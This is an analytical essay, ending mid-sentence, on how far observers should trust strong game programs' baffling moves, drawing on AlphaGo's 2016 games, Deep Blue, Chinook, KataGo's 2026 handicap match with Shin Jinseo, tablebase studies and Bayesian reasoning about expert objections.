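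DeepMind therefore conceded a mistake, at least in the ordinary sense. It is harder to establish whether AlphaGo made a mistake that turned a winning position into a losing one. The experts who saw an error disagreed about where it was. Redmond put it at move 48, while Fan found nothing wrong with move 48 and objected to move 58. The British Go Association reports that Redmond estimated the loss at only about five points.

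Fan calls the exchange at 58 "foolish" by the human standard of looking for the best move, but he denies that it put White behind. The dead stones still had some use. Black could earlier have refuted White's move 60, but the refutation no longer worked because the dead stones could now come back to life during it. By move 68, White had taken a large profit at the bottom and shut Black into the corner.

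This compensation explains why the exchange did not lose the game, but it does not show that the exchange was better than saving the group. Fan himself says AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game early.

His other evidence is AlphaGo's win probability, for which he gives these figures:

| After move | AlphaGo's win probability |
|---|---|
| 26 | 56% |
| 68 | above 70% |
| 80 | 76% |
| 90 | 84% |
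| 106 | 86% |
| 144 | 92% |

AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances hardly changed at move 58 of game 5, and Fan takes this as a sign that AlphaGo was not confused as it had been in game 4. This is weak evidence on its own, because the estimate also stayed high just after AlphaGo's error in game 4 and fell only eight moves later. In game 5 the estimate never fell back, but Lee helped. Fan calls Lee's move 79 a tremendous blunder and blames it mainly on the sense of superiority Lee felt after his unexpected gains. So AlphaGo's doubtful exchange may have helped it win by making Lee overconfident, which would not count as skill.

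Lee was only about 2.5 points behind when he resigned, so a five-point error could have decided a slightly different game.

Silver remembers that the team spent game 5 convinced that AlphaGo was in another delusion, and accepted only in the last few moves that its estimate had been right. He concludes that designers should trust a system once it judges better than they do. But two days earlier, the same trust would have led the team to believe AlphaGo had a 70% chance of winning when it was losing.

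### Deep Blue in 1997

Chess had been through a similar episode two decades earlier, when IBM's computer Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Kasparov had already been impressed by a surprising move in the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, when the program gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage, which he believed no computer would do. In *Chasm of comprehension*, Wei quotes his account of sensing "a new kind of intelligence" across the table.

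In game 1 of the 1997 rematch, Deep Blue was losing when it made a rook move that looked pointless, its 44th. It resigned a move later. According to Frederic Friedel, who was helping Kasparov, Kasparov's team tried to explain the move that night. They found that the more natural rook move would also have lost, to a checkmate some 20 moves away, and concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated this. But Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had made the program pick a move at random.

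If Campbell is right, the team found a deep reason for a move the program had chosen at random. Their analysis may still have been correct, since the natural move can lose to a distant mate whether or not the program saw it. Deep Blue was losing whatever it played, so the random move probably wasn't a real mistake either.

In game 2 Deep Blue played very well and Kasparov resigned. Analysts then found that he could have drawn by *perpetual check*, an endless series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. Wei quotes a news report of the press conference at the end of the match, where Kasparov said he had missed the draw because Deep Blue had played so brilliantly that he assumed it would have ruled one out. He said he could not understand how such a powerful machine had missed something so simple.

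His reasoning was close to Yudkowsky's rule. He judged the program stronger than himself and inferred that it had not left him an escape, so he didn't look hard enough for one. This cost him half a point in a match that he lost by 3½ to 2½. (The later games might have gone differently after a draw, so nobody can say that he would have tied the match.)

The connection between the two games is disputed. In a popular version, the random rook move frightened Kasparov into resigning the next game, but at the press conference he pointed to the quality of Deep Blue's play in game 2. Wei treats the bug story as legend and reports a version in which a move in game 2 was also a glitch. Campbell's account covers only the rook move. Kasparov hinted that the Deep Blue team had behaved improperly, and he complained that IBM would not show him the printouts of the program's calculations. When a reporter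 asked if he was accusing IBM of cheating, he said he had no idea what was happening behind the curtain.

### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

In 1990 Marion Tinsley, the world checkers champion, played an exhibition match against Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues built at the University of Alberta. According to Schaeffer, he had barely made Chinook's tenth move on the board in one game when Tinsley told him that he would regret it.

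Schaeffer was unimpressed. His program was searching about 20 moves ahead and rated its own position as better. A few moves later its assessment dropped to equal, then to slightly worse, and eventually Schaeffer's team resigned. Tinsley wrote afterwards that he had seen the win by move 11. Schaeffer found that Chinook would have had to search about 60 moves ahead to see that its tenth move lost.

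Chinook's estimate was slow to reflect its mistake, as AlphaGo's was in game 4, and a spectator who trusted the number on the screen would have been wrong in both cases. In Chinook's game, though, Tinsley saw the mistake at once. He had an unusual advantage because he had studied checkers for decades, and its positions are simple enough for a great player to read some of them out to the end.

### Famous moves and the games they come from

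People remember a strange move mostly for what happened afterwards. Move 37 became a symbol of machine creativity after AlphaGo won the game, while the moves after move 78 came to be seen as a bug after it lost. Google described a doubtful early move in game 5 more mildly once AlphaGo had won. Move 78 is likewise famous as a stroke of genius, although it depended on a wrong answer. Celebrated moves are therefore a poor sample for estimating how often strange moves are good, because winning helped make them famous.

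Chagnon's essay *Flesh, Blood, and Ego* shows how the result of a game can shape the story told about it. She recalls that analysts agreed AlphaGo was making multiple errors in game 5 and that people in the audience laughed. When she describes the win, she presents the odd moves as something no human champion would have dared to try, and says that AlphaGo seemed to have learned from move 78. But a program can win despite its errors, and nothing in Fan's commentary suggests that the errors won the game.

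A win is weak evidence that a particular move was good, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a program plays one baffling move in each of 1,000 games, and that 200 of these moves are bad. It wins 98% of the games with a good baffling move and 80% of the games with a bad one, which gives 784 wins with good moves and 160 with bad ones. A win therefore lowers the chance that a given move was bad only from 20% to 17%. A loss raises it from 20% to 71%, since 40 of the 56 lost games contain a bad move.

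So for a strong program, a defeat is much more informative than a victory. These numbers also assume that a bad move lowers the program's chance of winning by 18 percentage points. The drop is smaller against an opponent who rarely punishes errors, so a win is then even less informative about the move.

A move's strangeness is not evidence that it is good. If good and bad moves baffle observers equally often, a baffled observer should not change their opinion of the move. Confidence in the move has to come from other evidence, such as the program's record or an analysis by another program.

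Deferring to the program can still be sensible, but it has drawbacks. Kasparov lost half a point by deferring. The consequ,ences were milder for the commentators on game 4, who were slower to call AlphaGo's bad moves bad because they had seen its odd moves succeed all week. An observer who always defers will miss any error that the program itself does not report.

### The reply that these programs were too weak

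One could object that all these examples come from programs roughly level with the best humans. Tinsley was better than the Chinook of 1990. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by a single point. The AlphaGo of March 2016 was stronger than Lee, but Lee still won a game against it.

The gap then grew quickly. Fortune (2017) reports that a later version won all 60 of its online games, including against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player of the time. *Learning to Play* (2026) records that Ke also lost all three games of an official match in May 2017. Go Magic adds that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat the 60–0 version in 89 games out of 100, and cites estimates that it was about three stones stronger than the program Lee had faced. On this view, game 4 belongs to a period that ended within a year, and it shouldn't make an expert more confident in objecting to a current program's move.

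This reply accounts for much of the evidence. Later AlphaGo versions and KataGo handle move 78, and nobody has beaten DeepMind's later versions in official play. But it treats strength as a single quantity, which Silver's description of the delusions suggests is wrong. The AlphaGo of 2016 was already far stronger than Lee in most games but far weaker in some positions. More training can raise a program's average strength and still leave a few positions that it plays badly.

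The reply is also easier to make in hindsight. After game 3, Yudkowsky and many others thought AlphaGo far outclassed Lee, and they learned about the hole in its play only because Lee found it in game 4. Someone at Huang's talk in Leiden asked how many more such holes remained in the network. It is impossible to tell from a long run of wins against people who are simply trying to play well, and researchers who went looking for holes in KataGo have since found some.

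## The case that strange moves come from a different aim

AlphaGo's developers trained it to win, but many people who watched its games judged each move by the points it gained or lost. A move that serves one of these aims can look like a blunder to someone who assumes the other. Such a move needs no insight that experts lack, and it need not involve an error by the program. (A program's *aim* here is the quantity that its search maximises.)

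### One choice under different aims

Suppose a program is ahead late in a game and is choosing between two moves. Move A defends a weak group and gives a 98% chance of winning by 1 point. Move B takes more territory but leaves the group open to attack, and it gives a 95% chance of winning by 10 points. To calculate the average score, assume the program loses the remaining games by 5 points.

| Aim | Move A | Move B | Choice |
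|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability alone | 98% | 95% | A |
| Average score alone | 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.88 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25 | B |
| Win probability, plus 0.1 percentage points per point of average score | 98.1 | 95.9 | A |
| Win probability, plus 0.5 percentage points per point of average score | 98.4 | 99.6 | B |

The assumed size of the losses hardly matters, because B has the higher average score unless the losses are by more than 284 points, which is most of the board. A program that weighs both score and winning chances switches from A to B once a point counts for more than about 0.36 percentage points of winning chances.

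Move A need not be a real mistake, even if a commentator who counts points says it throws away nine, because a one-point win is still a win. Move B need not be a mistake either, because a position with a 95% win probability may still be a certain win under perfect play.

Human players also want to win, so an expert's preference for B needs explaining. Alex Irpan, who had used tree search in his own research, suggested a reason in his notes on AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. People know their estimates of the score are imprecise. If an estimate can be off by two points either way, a player won't aim to win by one point, and a larger lead also leaves room for mistakes. If two points is the standard deviation of the error, a player who counts a one-point lead is actually ahead only about 69% of the time, while a player who counts a ten-point lead is almost certainly ahead. B therefore gives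 that player the better chance of winning.

An expert and a program can have the same aim but differ in how precisely they judge the score. Playing for a one-point win makes sense only for a player who can tell a one-point lead from a one-point deficit, so a strange move that seems to come from a different aim can still depend on the program's skill.

### Irpan's distinction between misplay and consolidation

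In the endgame of game 2, AlphaGo gave up points with a move that many commentators called a mistake. Irpan gives two explanations for such moves. The program may have misplayed because its search did not detect that the move lowered its chances of winning. Or the search may have found that the move raised those chances despite the lost points, for instance by forcing a series of replies that leaves less of the board uncertain. Irpan calls this *consolidation* and advises suspecting it whenever the program goes on to win, and especially in the endgame, where programs like AlphaGo are strongest.

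He also corrects a popular version of the argument, in which AlphaGo prefers a 90% chance of winning by 1 point to an 80% chance of winning by 10. AlphaGo would choose the 90%, but only because 90% is higher than 80%. Points matter only through their effect on the chance of winning.

Irpan's distinction is useful, but his rule for telling the two cases apart is weak. A strong program usually wins even after a bad move, so a win is weak evidence that the move was consolidation. The rule also depends on the program's estimate being right. Irpan wrote after game 2 that game programs have "an exact quantification of their uncertainty". Three days later, in game 4, AlphaGo estimated its winning chances at about 70% when it was probably losing. A program that gives up points to protect a lead it doesn't have may lose its last chance to win.

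By game 5, viewers had started to take a slack move by AlphaGo as a sign that it was ahead and an aggressive one as a sign that it was behind. Irpan saw some correlation but thought it was far from clear-cut.

### When every move wins or every move loses

The two explanations also leave out the case where giving up points neither helps nor hurts. If a program is far enough ahead, nearly every sensible move wins, and its aim doesn't favor the one that keeps the most points. Go players call a move that needlessly gives up points *slack*.

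The selection rule for AlphaGo's search shows how this happens. Suppose the better of two moves wins 99.6% of the time and a slack move, which gives up five points, wins 99.5%. On AlphaGo's scale from −1 to +1, their values differ by 0.002. Suppose also that the policy network gives the better move a probability of 0.2 and the slack move 0.3. With c = 5, the slack move's larger exploration bonus outweighs the difference in value for a long time. The better move catches up in visits only when

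**0.002 = 5 × (0.3 − 0.2) × √N / (N/2)**

which gives N = 250,000. In any shorter search, the slack move has the most visits. AlphaGo searches longer when the most visited move isn't the highest valued one, but a difference this small is easily lost in the noise of its estimates. So a slack move may be careful consolidation, or it may mean only that the policy network slightly favoured it.

KataGo behaves differently because its search adds a bonus for points to the value of winning, as Wu's paper describes. If each point of score were worth 0.1 percentage points, the slack move's five-point loss would widen the gap from 0.002 to 0.012, and the better move would catch up after about 7,000 visits. The bonus therefore favors moves that gain points even after the game is decided.

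In Wu's design, KataGo's score bonus counts for less than the win itself, so the program will still give up points if enough winning chances are at stake. The Yangcheng Evening News report *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) therefore overstates the difference between the two programs when it contrasts AlphaGo, which plays safe once it is ahead, with KataGo, which it describes as a perfectionist that seeks the largest possible margin.

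Lost positions produce strange moves for a related reason. When every move loses against correct play, a program that maximises win probability favours moves that win if the opponent makes a mistake. Many of these are threats with one obvious answer. When the opponent finds it, the threat is gone and the program, often worse off than before, plays another.

Irpan saw a simple example of such a move when he tested tree search on tic-tac-toe. If the opponent had two ways to complete a line, the program blocked neither and put two of its own marks in a row, because its best chance was that the opponent would miss the win and give it another turn. He thinks the same process explains AlphaGo's collapse in game 4. A human who was behind would assume that Lee could see an obvious threat, and would limit the damage and wait for an opportunity elsewhere. AlphaGo had no model of Lee, so its search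 could only estimate how the game would go if it played on against itself.

A score bonus helps here too. With it, the program rates losing by 5 points above losing by 30, and a quiet move above a pointless threat that loses two points.

### How often programs err when the result is open

If this account is right, programs should make most of their apparent mistakes after the result is settled. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) provide the best figures on this in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They compared 200 professional games played since 2016 in major tournaments with long time limits with 200 games from open tournaments for Go programs. They had KataGo evaluate each position at 1,000 visits and compared the score after the move played with the score after KataGo's preferred move. They counted a loss of more than three points as an error.

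| Error rate per move | Programs | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| All positions in the first 200 moves | 0.210 | 0.050 |
| Contested positions only | 0.021 | 0.044 |

Across all positions, the programs appear to err about four times as often as professionals. But in *contested positions*, where KataGo gives each side a 10% to 90% chance of winning, they err about half as often as professionals.

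Cerioli and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. Programs that are winning easily play slack moves, and programs that have clearly lost keep playing where a professional would resign. The losing programs make *desperate moves*, such as hopeless invasions of settled territory, and each one counts as an error. KataGo's estimates of the median final lead, 70.5 points for the programs and 12.4 for the professionals, support the second reason.

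The error rates also suggest that roughly nine in ten or more of the programs' errors came after the game had left the contested range. Even if every position had been contested, the rate of 0.021 for contested positions would account for only a tenth of the overall rate of 0.210. A spectator who counts lost points over a whole game will therefore get a very misleading idea of how well the programs play.

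But this doesn't show that a different aim caused all those errors, because the study did not count slack and desperate moves separately from ordinary bad play. The tournament programs ranged from amateur strength to superhuman, and a weak program in a lost position may lose another ten points because it plays badly, whatever its search maximises.

The comparison in contested positions is also skewed, because Cerioli and colleagues drop the rest of a game once it leaves the 10–90% range, which happens much earlier in the programs' games than in the professionals'. The programs' average therefore gives more weight to the opening, where professionals also make almost no errors. The professionals' average includes more late positions, where their error rate approaches 15%. The programs' error rate stays low at every stage, which suggests that they are more accurate, but few of their games are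 still contested late on.

KataGo's evaluations are also imperfect. It did not play in the games, but it shares its basic design with many of the programs that did. Cerioli and colleagues warn that this may favour those programs over humans, and that some arrangements of stones systematically mislead networks like KataGo's. An error that KataGo shares with the players would not appear in either row of the table. And because the measure is points, a move that gives up four points to improve an 85% chance of winning counts as an error, even in a contested position.

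### Shin Jinseo's handicap games

A program can also have a different aim because it starts the game behind. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, took two handicap stones against KataGo in Seoul. The Go teacher Nate Morse explains in his interview with Lantz that KataGo, playing White, received only half a point of komi. This gave Shin a lead of about 18.5 points before the first move, and programs estimated his chance of winning at 99%.

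Shin had five hours, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. It ran on four graphics cards. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that it could consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
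| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

In game 1, KataGo's second stone (move 3) was a distant approach to the top right corner, three spaces from the stone there. Hong Min-pyo, the coach of the Korean national team, said on television that he had never seen the move before, according to Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용*. His remark shows that the move was rare, not that it was bad.

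Shin said afterwards that the move was completely unexpected. Yangcheng Evening News reports that he felt two moves had wiped out everything he had prepared, and he even wanted to ask to restart the game. He most regretted how much it had affected his state of mind. Morse says Shin took it as a sign that KataGo would play moves designed to exploit him rather than the best moves. He responded too defensively, then felt forced to be too aggressive. He still led in the middle of the game, but he slipped at move 90, and his attack at move 102 failed.

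### Why a program that starts behind needs its opponent's errors

Fair komi is about 7.5 points, so a lead of 18.5 is almost certainly enough for Black to win under perfect play. In that case, White can win only if Black makes a serious mistake. White's best move is the one that makes Black's mistakes most likely or largest, which may not be the move that keeps the score closest.

The program's normal estimates are a poor guide to traps. Suppose a quiet move gives White a 2% chance of winning, whoever the opponent is, while a trap wins if Black answers wrongly and loses otherwise. A human answers wrongly 10% of the time, and a copy of the program 1% of the time. Against the human, the trap is five times as good as the quiet move, but a program that learned from games against itself rates the trap at 1% and plays the quiet move.

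KataGo has a handicap mode to deal with this. Its developers trained it in games where one side searched more than the other, so that the stronger side learned what works against a weaker player. Wu, who posts on a Go forum as lightvector, noticed that the new version no longer opened high-handicap games by invading all four corners at the *3-3 point*, three lines from each edge, as KataGo had before. It still tended to play these invasions in even games. Wu suggested that they might settle the position too quickly and make the game "too easy" for the weaker side. The moves that replace them may look inferior by the standards of an even game.

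The strange third move in game 1 looks like a product of handicap mode, and Morse first assumed it was. But he says the organisers had turned down some of KataGo's handicap features for the match, and he expects handicap mode to be switched on for a future one. The ordinary program may have chosen the move because, at a 1% win probability, it rated many openings about equally. If so, the move upset Shin's preparation by luck.

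Shin's view of KataGo counts against the idea that losing programs always gamble. "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). KataGo's score bonus would produce this behaviour, as would the low value that traps get in self-play. Morse also thought KataGo was not aggressive enough in a handicap game.

Patience can also be a reasonable way to catch up. Shin made about 110 moves in game 3. At the error rate that Cerioli and colleagues measured over all positions, an average professional would make five or six errors over that many moves, losing more than 16 points, not counting smaller losses. A program could therefore make up most of an 18.5-point deficit by playing accurately and waiting, though Shin's lead shrank by only 7 points.

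In game 2, KataGo's choice of opening may have relied on the wrong kind of error. The game began with one of the longest and most complicated standard sequences in Go. Morse explains that a player who met it for the first time would be very likely to go wrong, and nothing in KataGo's training told it that an opponent could have memorised the answers. Shin played more than 50 moves of it correctly, by which time a quarter of the board was settled and KataGo had less room to catch up. (A second report from the same Chinese paper, Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), credits Shin with choosing the sequence.)

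Shin also gave up points on purpose in game 3, accepting a small loss in the top right to avoid complications. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* reports that the commentator, Park Jung-sang, praised the decision and said Shin knew he was losing points there. Commentators had called AlphaGo's similar concession in 2016 a mistake. Park could recognise Shin's concession as consolidation because Shin had said before the match that he would avoid fights.

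In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*, Shin says that defending a lead worked with a handicap but would be unlikely to beat KataGo in an even game, where he would have to return to his usual fighting style and create complications. He would want to win either game, but he would choose riskier moves without the handicap.

### Strange moves that a different aim does not explain

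Any odd move can be explained afterwards as the program protecting its lead, so the explanation is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong. It predicts that slack moves come when the program's win probability is already high, and desperate moves when it is very low. It also predicts that a program that plays for points will avoid most slack moves in the same positions.

AlphaGo's aim of winning by any margin can't explain why Move 37 looked strange, because KataGo takes the score into account and still rates the move close to the best available. Nor can it explain AlphaGo's six stones along the second line, because the position was still open. Those stones must reflect a better judgment of what keeping White's stones apart was worth.

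In game 5 against Lee, AlphaGo made the doubtful exchange at move 58 when it was only moderately ahead by its own estimate, so it was neither protecting a safe lead nor gambling in a lost position. A different aim also cannot explain why it missed a standard tactical trick, since the trick would have served either aim.

A different aim may explain AlphaGo's bizarre moves near the end of game 4, when its estimated chance of winning was low. It does not explain AlphaGo's moves from 79 to 87. AlphaGo was still the favourite by its own estimate then, so those moves were not attempts to rescue a losing position, and they
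gave up a won position, contrary to its aim of winning.

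## How much a strong record should count against an expert's eye

An expert who calls a program's move a mistake may be right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance. It needs three numbers:

- b, the *base rate*: the share of the program's moves that are real mistakes, in positions like the one on the board
- h, the *hit rate*: the share of those mistakes that the expert objects to
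- f, the *false-alarm rate*: the share of the program's good moves that the expert objects to anyway

If the expert objects to a move, the chance that it is a mistake is

**b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)**

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of a program's moves are mistakes, and that an expert objects to 90% of the mistakes and 10% of the good moves. Out of 10,000 moves, 200 are mistakes, and the expert objects to 180 of them. The expert also objects to 980 of the 9,800 good moves. So even with an excellent eye, the expert is right in only 180 of 1,160 objections, or about 16%.

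Now suppose the same expert, no better at spotting mistakes than before, reviews 10,000 moves from a type of position in which half of the program's moves are mistakes. The expert objects to 4,500 mistakes and 500 good moves, so 90% of the objections are right.

An objection multiplies the odds that the move is a mistake by h/f, which is 9 for this expert. Odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49, and even odds become 9 to 1. The table shows how likely an objection from each of four invented experts is to be right.

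| Expert objects to | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of mistakes, 1% of good moves | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% of mistakes, 10% of good moves | 16% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% of mistakes, 10% of good moves | 6% | 25% | 75% |
| 10% of mistakes, 10% of good moves | 2% | 10% | 50% |

When mistakes are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. In the second row, raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% would increase the chance of a mistake only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to 65%. An expert who rarely objects therefore deserves more attention than one who objects often. Even a 16% chance is eight times the base rate, so the move is worth checking, but that chance is too low to justify overruling it.

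### Which number the two sides dispute

People who defend a strange move by citing the program's record are arguing that b is low. Yudkowsky's efficiency argument is about h/f instead. If a judge cannot detect a program's mistakes, h/f is 1 (the last row of the table), and the judge's objections carry no information.

People who side with the expert usually cite professionals' skill at spotting mistakes, which was established on human moves. Professionals may miss more mistakes and object to more good moves when they judge a program. Search tends to remove mistakes that have a short refutation, which are the easiest for an expert to see, so those that remain are harder to spot. Experts also raise more false alarms when good moves break their rules of thumb. Suppose that, among moves as strange as AlphaGo's move 37, an expert objects to 90% of the bad ones and 80% of the good ones. If 2% of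 such moves are mistakes, an objection raises the chance of a mistake to only 2.2%.

The expert has a better argument if the program often misplays this kind of position, which it can do while making few mistakes overall. If 1% of positions belong to a type in which half of the program's moves are mistakes, they add only half a percentage point to its overall mistake rate. A program with an overall rate of 2% would then have a rate of about 1.5% in all other positions. Both sides can be right about these rates and disagree only about whether the position belongs to that type.

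The expert doesn't have to be sure that the position is of the bad type. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it is, b is about 6%, and an objection from the 90%-and-10% expert is right 38% of the time. If the chance is even, the objection is right 76% of the time.

A winning streak is weak evidence of how well a program plays rare types of position. The later version of AlphaGo that won 60 out of 60 online games was clearly very strong, but even a program that loses 5% of its games has nearly a one-in-twenty chance of winning 60 in a row. If a program had a weakness that came up in one game in 1,000 and always made it lose, the weakness would have only about a 6% chance of appearing in 60 games.

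### Positions with known answers

Nobody can measure b directly in the middle of a game of Go or chess, because nobody knows which moves are real mistakes. Tablebases make this possible for chess endings with few pieces. Programmers build one by working backwards from checkmate:

1. List every legal position with a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every position in which Black is already checkmated as a win for White.
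3. Mark every position in which White has a move to a marked position.
4. Mark every position in which all of Black's moves lead to marked positions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they add nothing new.

The programmers do the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the programmers build the smaller tables first. The number of rounds it takes to mark a position gives its distance to mate. The method uses no value network or rules of thumb, so a tablebase cannot reproduce the misconceptions of the players it is used to check.

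Lichess's *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* announces tables for every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. The tables' moves lead to the quickest winning capture, pawn move or mate, so they can seem roundabout to someone who expects the shortest route to checkmate, even though they never give up a win.

Researchers can also use a tablebase to test human experts. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) counts only real mistakes as errors. In positions with few pieces, amateurs often err, and even the world's best players err too often to ignore.

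### Perfect play that masters misjudged

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built an early tablebase for king and queen against king and rook, and connected it to his chess machine Belle. The side with the queen normally wins. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, top players at a tournament in New Jersey said that winning was quite easy, then repeatedly failed to beat the database's defence.

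One of them was the US champion Walter Browne. *Mark Rubery Chess* dates his attempt to 1978. A chess player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and Browne could not win in time. DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle* records that Browne conceded the draw after 45 moves. He prepared better for a rematch and captured the rook on move 50.

Rubery suggests that the masters were so confident because the ending looks easy in tournaments, where human defenders usually don't know how to make it difficult. The masters' good record against people misled them about how hard it would be to beat a perfect opponent. But the accounts do not show them calling a particular perfect move a mistake, and none of Belle's moves could have been a real mistake, because its position was lost from the start.

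*Reference Fallible Endgame Play* defines a range of model players, from one who moves at random to one who plays perfectly, and uses it to assess how well the two Browne games were played. This kind of assessment can draw on every move, while a win-loss record adds only one result per game.

A better example of perfect moves that look senseless comes from the 1991 work of Lewis Stiller, the first person to explore endings with six pieces. In one of his positions, White has a rook and bishop against two knights, and the first capture comes on move 223. On six of the first seven moves, White's king walks down the edge of the board into a corner, mostly to escape checks. Chess players learn to bring the king towards the centre in the endgame, so this looks like a retreat by a player who is losing.

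Experts had considered this ending a draw, along with rook and knight against two knights. Stiller found that White wins in about 95% of positions. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, who published the moves, thought a grandmaster would play these endings no better than a beginner.

In ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, readers can test themselves on an ending with rook and knight against two knights. Eight moves into the solution, White has only one move that keeps the win, rook to h7. ChessBase asks readers to write down five candidates before looking and then check whether the right move is among them. If Krabbé is right, a grandmaster's objection to a move in this ending is almost no evidence of whether the move is good. A tablebase never makes a real mistake, so b is zero and no objection to its moves can be right, however good the expert.

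These endings are an extreme case. Krabbé points out that they have never occurred in actual games, so experts had no experience of them. They prove that a perfect move can look aimless, but a neural network program's strange moves are not necessarily perfect.

### How often strong programs err on solved positions

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, measured the mistakes of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program with two networks and a tree search like AlphaGo's. They tested it on all the non-trivial positions in nine endings with three or four pieces, about 20.7 million in total. They did not count a move as a mistake just because it delayed a win. They tested two versions of the network, one from an early stage of training and one that was the strongest of its generation at the time.

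The error rates below come from adding up their counts across all nine endings.

| Leela's network | Network alone | With 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Search cut the strong network's mistakes from 47,586 to 714, or one in about 29,000 positions. With 400 visits, the network made none in the three-piece endings.

Endings with one pawn on each side made up 23% of the positions but 59% of the mistakes that remained after search. In queen against rook, Browne's ending, only 3.4% of positions are draws, and the network without search went wrong in about 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the won positions. Haque and colleagues also found that the network erred more often in positions whose distance from mate was rare, perhaps because it had seen fewer of them in training.

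More search usually helped, but a small search sometimes replaced a good move with a bad one. In one position, the policy network slightly favoured a winning pawn move, but the value network overrated a king move that only draws. Leela therefore chose the king move in searches of up to 1,600 visits and switched to the pawn move for good after about 2,700. In another position, both networks favoured a drawing move, and Leela needed about 12,000 visits to stop choosing it. An observer who looked only at the shorter searches would have seen Leela keep choosing a bad move as it searched further.

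Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, compared Leela with Stockfish, a chess program with a smaller network and a more systematic search. They added some five-piece endings, using a 1% sample of the positions. With their networks alone, the programs had these error rates:

| Positions | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| All won positions | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All drawn positions | 1.67% | 1.07% |
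| Drawn positions, queen against rook | 9.6% | 4.6% |

The researchers then let both programs search up to 400 positions per move in four sets of four-piece endings, chosen because the programs' results there differed by a statistically significant amount. The number of mistakes fell sharply. They had set both programs to a rating of 2850, far below Stockfish's full strength, so these figures overstate the errors the programs make in normal use.

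Without search, Stockfish made some mistakes that people rarely make. In endings where White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly. Sadmine and colleagues note that human players seldom miss the chance to take such a pawn and leave the opponent with a bare king. An expert would probably catch a large share of these mistakes. But in most of the other endings with a single enemy pawn, attacked pawns were less common among the mistakes than among the correctly played positions, so "it misses free pawns" would be a poor general description of the program.

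Suppose the expert who objects to 90% of mistakes and 10% of good moves comments on these positions. Only about one in 3,000 objections to the strong version of Leela with search would be right, compared with about half of the objections to Stockfish's network alone in drawn positions of queen against rook.

Even the measured rates depend on which positions are included. A tablebase test weights every position equally, including many that would never come up in a game or where nearly every move is good. Puzzle composers choose positions because they are hard. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela a composed position with a forced checkmate that begins with a knight check. Leela had not found the mate after searching 60 million positions. It had spent 92.5% of its search on a capture that its policy network ranked higher, and 7.4% on the knight check. The solution sacrifices material when White is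 already behind, so the line looks bad until the search reaches the mate.

*Impartial Games* (2022) looks at positions in which the right move depends on whether the number of moves remaining is odd or even. In one, Leela's policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4%, although its value network correctly favoured the winning move. In another, Leela failed to find a forced win after more than a million search steps, while a traditional chess program would typically find it almost instantly. A more systematic program can therefore catch an error that further search by Leela did not correct.

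A program can make such errors with high confidence. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, with the exact values of positions in a solved game. AlphaZero played optimally with search and much worse without it. Its value network made a noticeable cluster of errors in which it very confidently predicted a loss in a won position, or the reverse. Search made up for these errors in that game, but it might not in a larger one.

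### Judging an expert who gives no reasons

Most spectators can't estimate an expert's hit rate or a program's base rate, because doing so takes knowledge of the game. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two experts who disagree, when the novice has no opinions about the subject that could settle the matter. He lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give
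- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

A spectator at a Go match has the same problem if the program counts as one of the experts. The program gives no reasons in words, so the first source provides almost no evidence from its side. Goldman distinguishes between being convinced by an argument and inferring from how a debate goes that one side knows more. A novice can make that inference without following the argument, for example if one expert answers every objection and the other can't. This partly applies to a program, because it can answer a proposed refutation with moves. A spectator may notice that the professional's attempts to punish a move keep failing, even if the spectator doesn't understand why.

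Agreement from others counts only if it is at least partly independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once the novice has heard the guru, the followers add nothing, even if they are exactly as reliable as he is. In terms of Bayes' rule, a second opinion multiplies the odds that the first is right by

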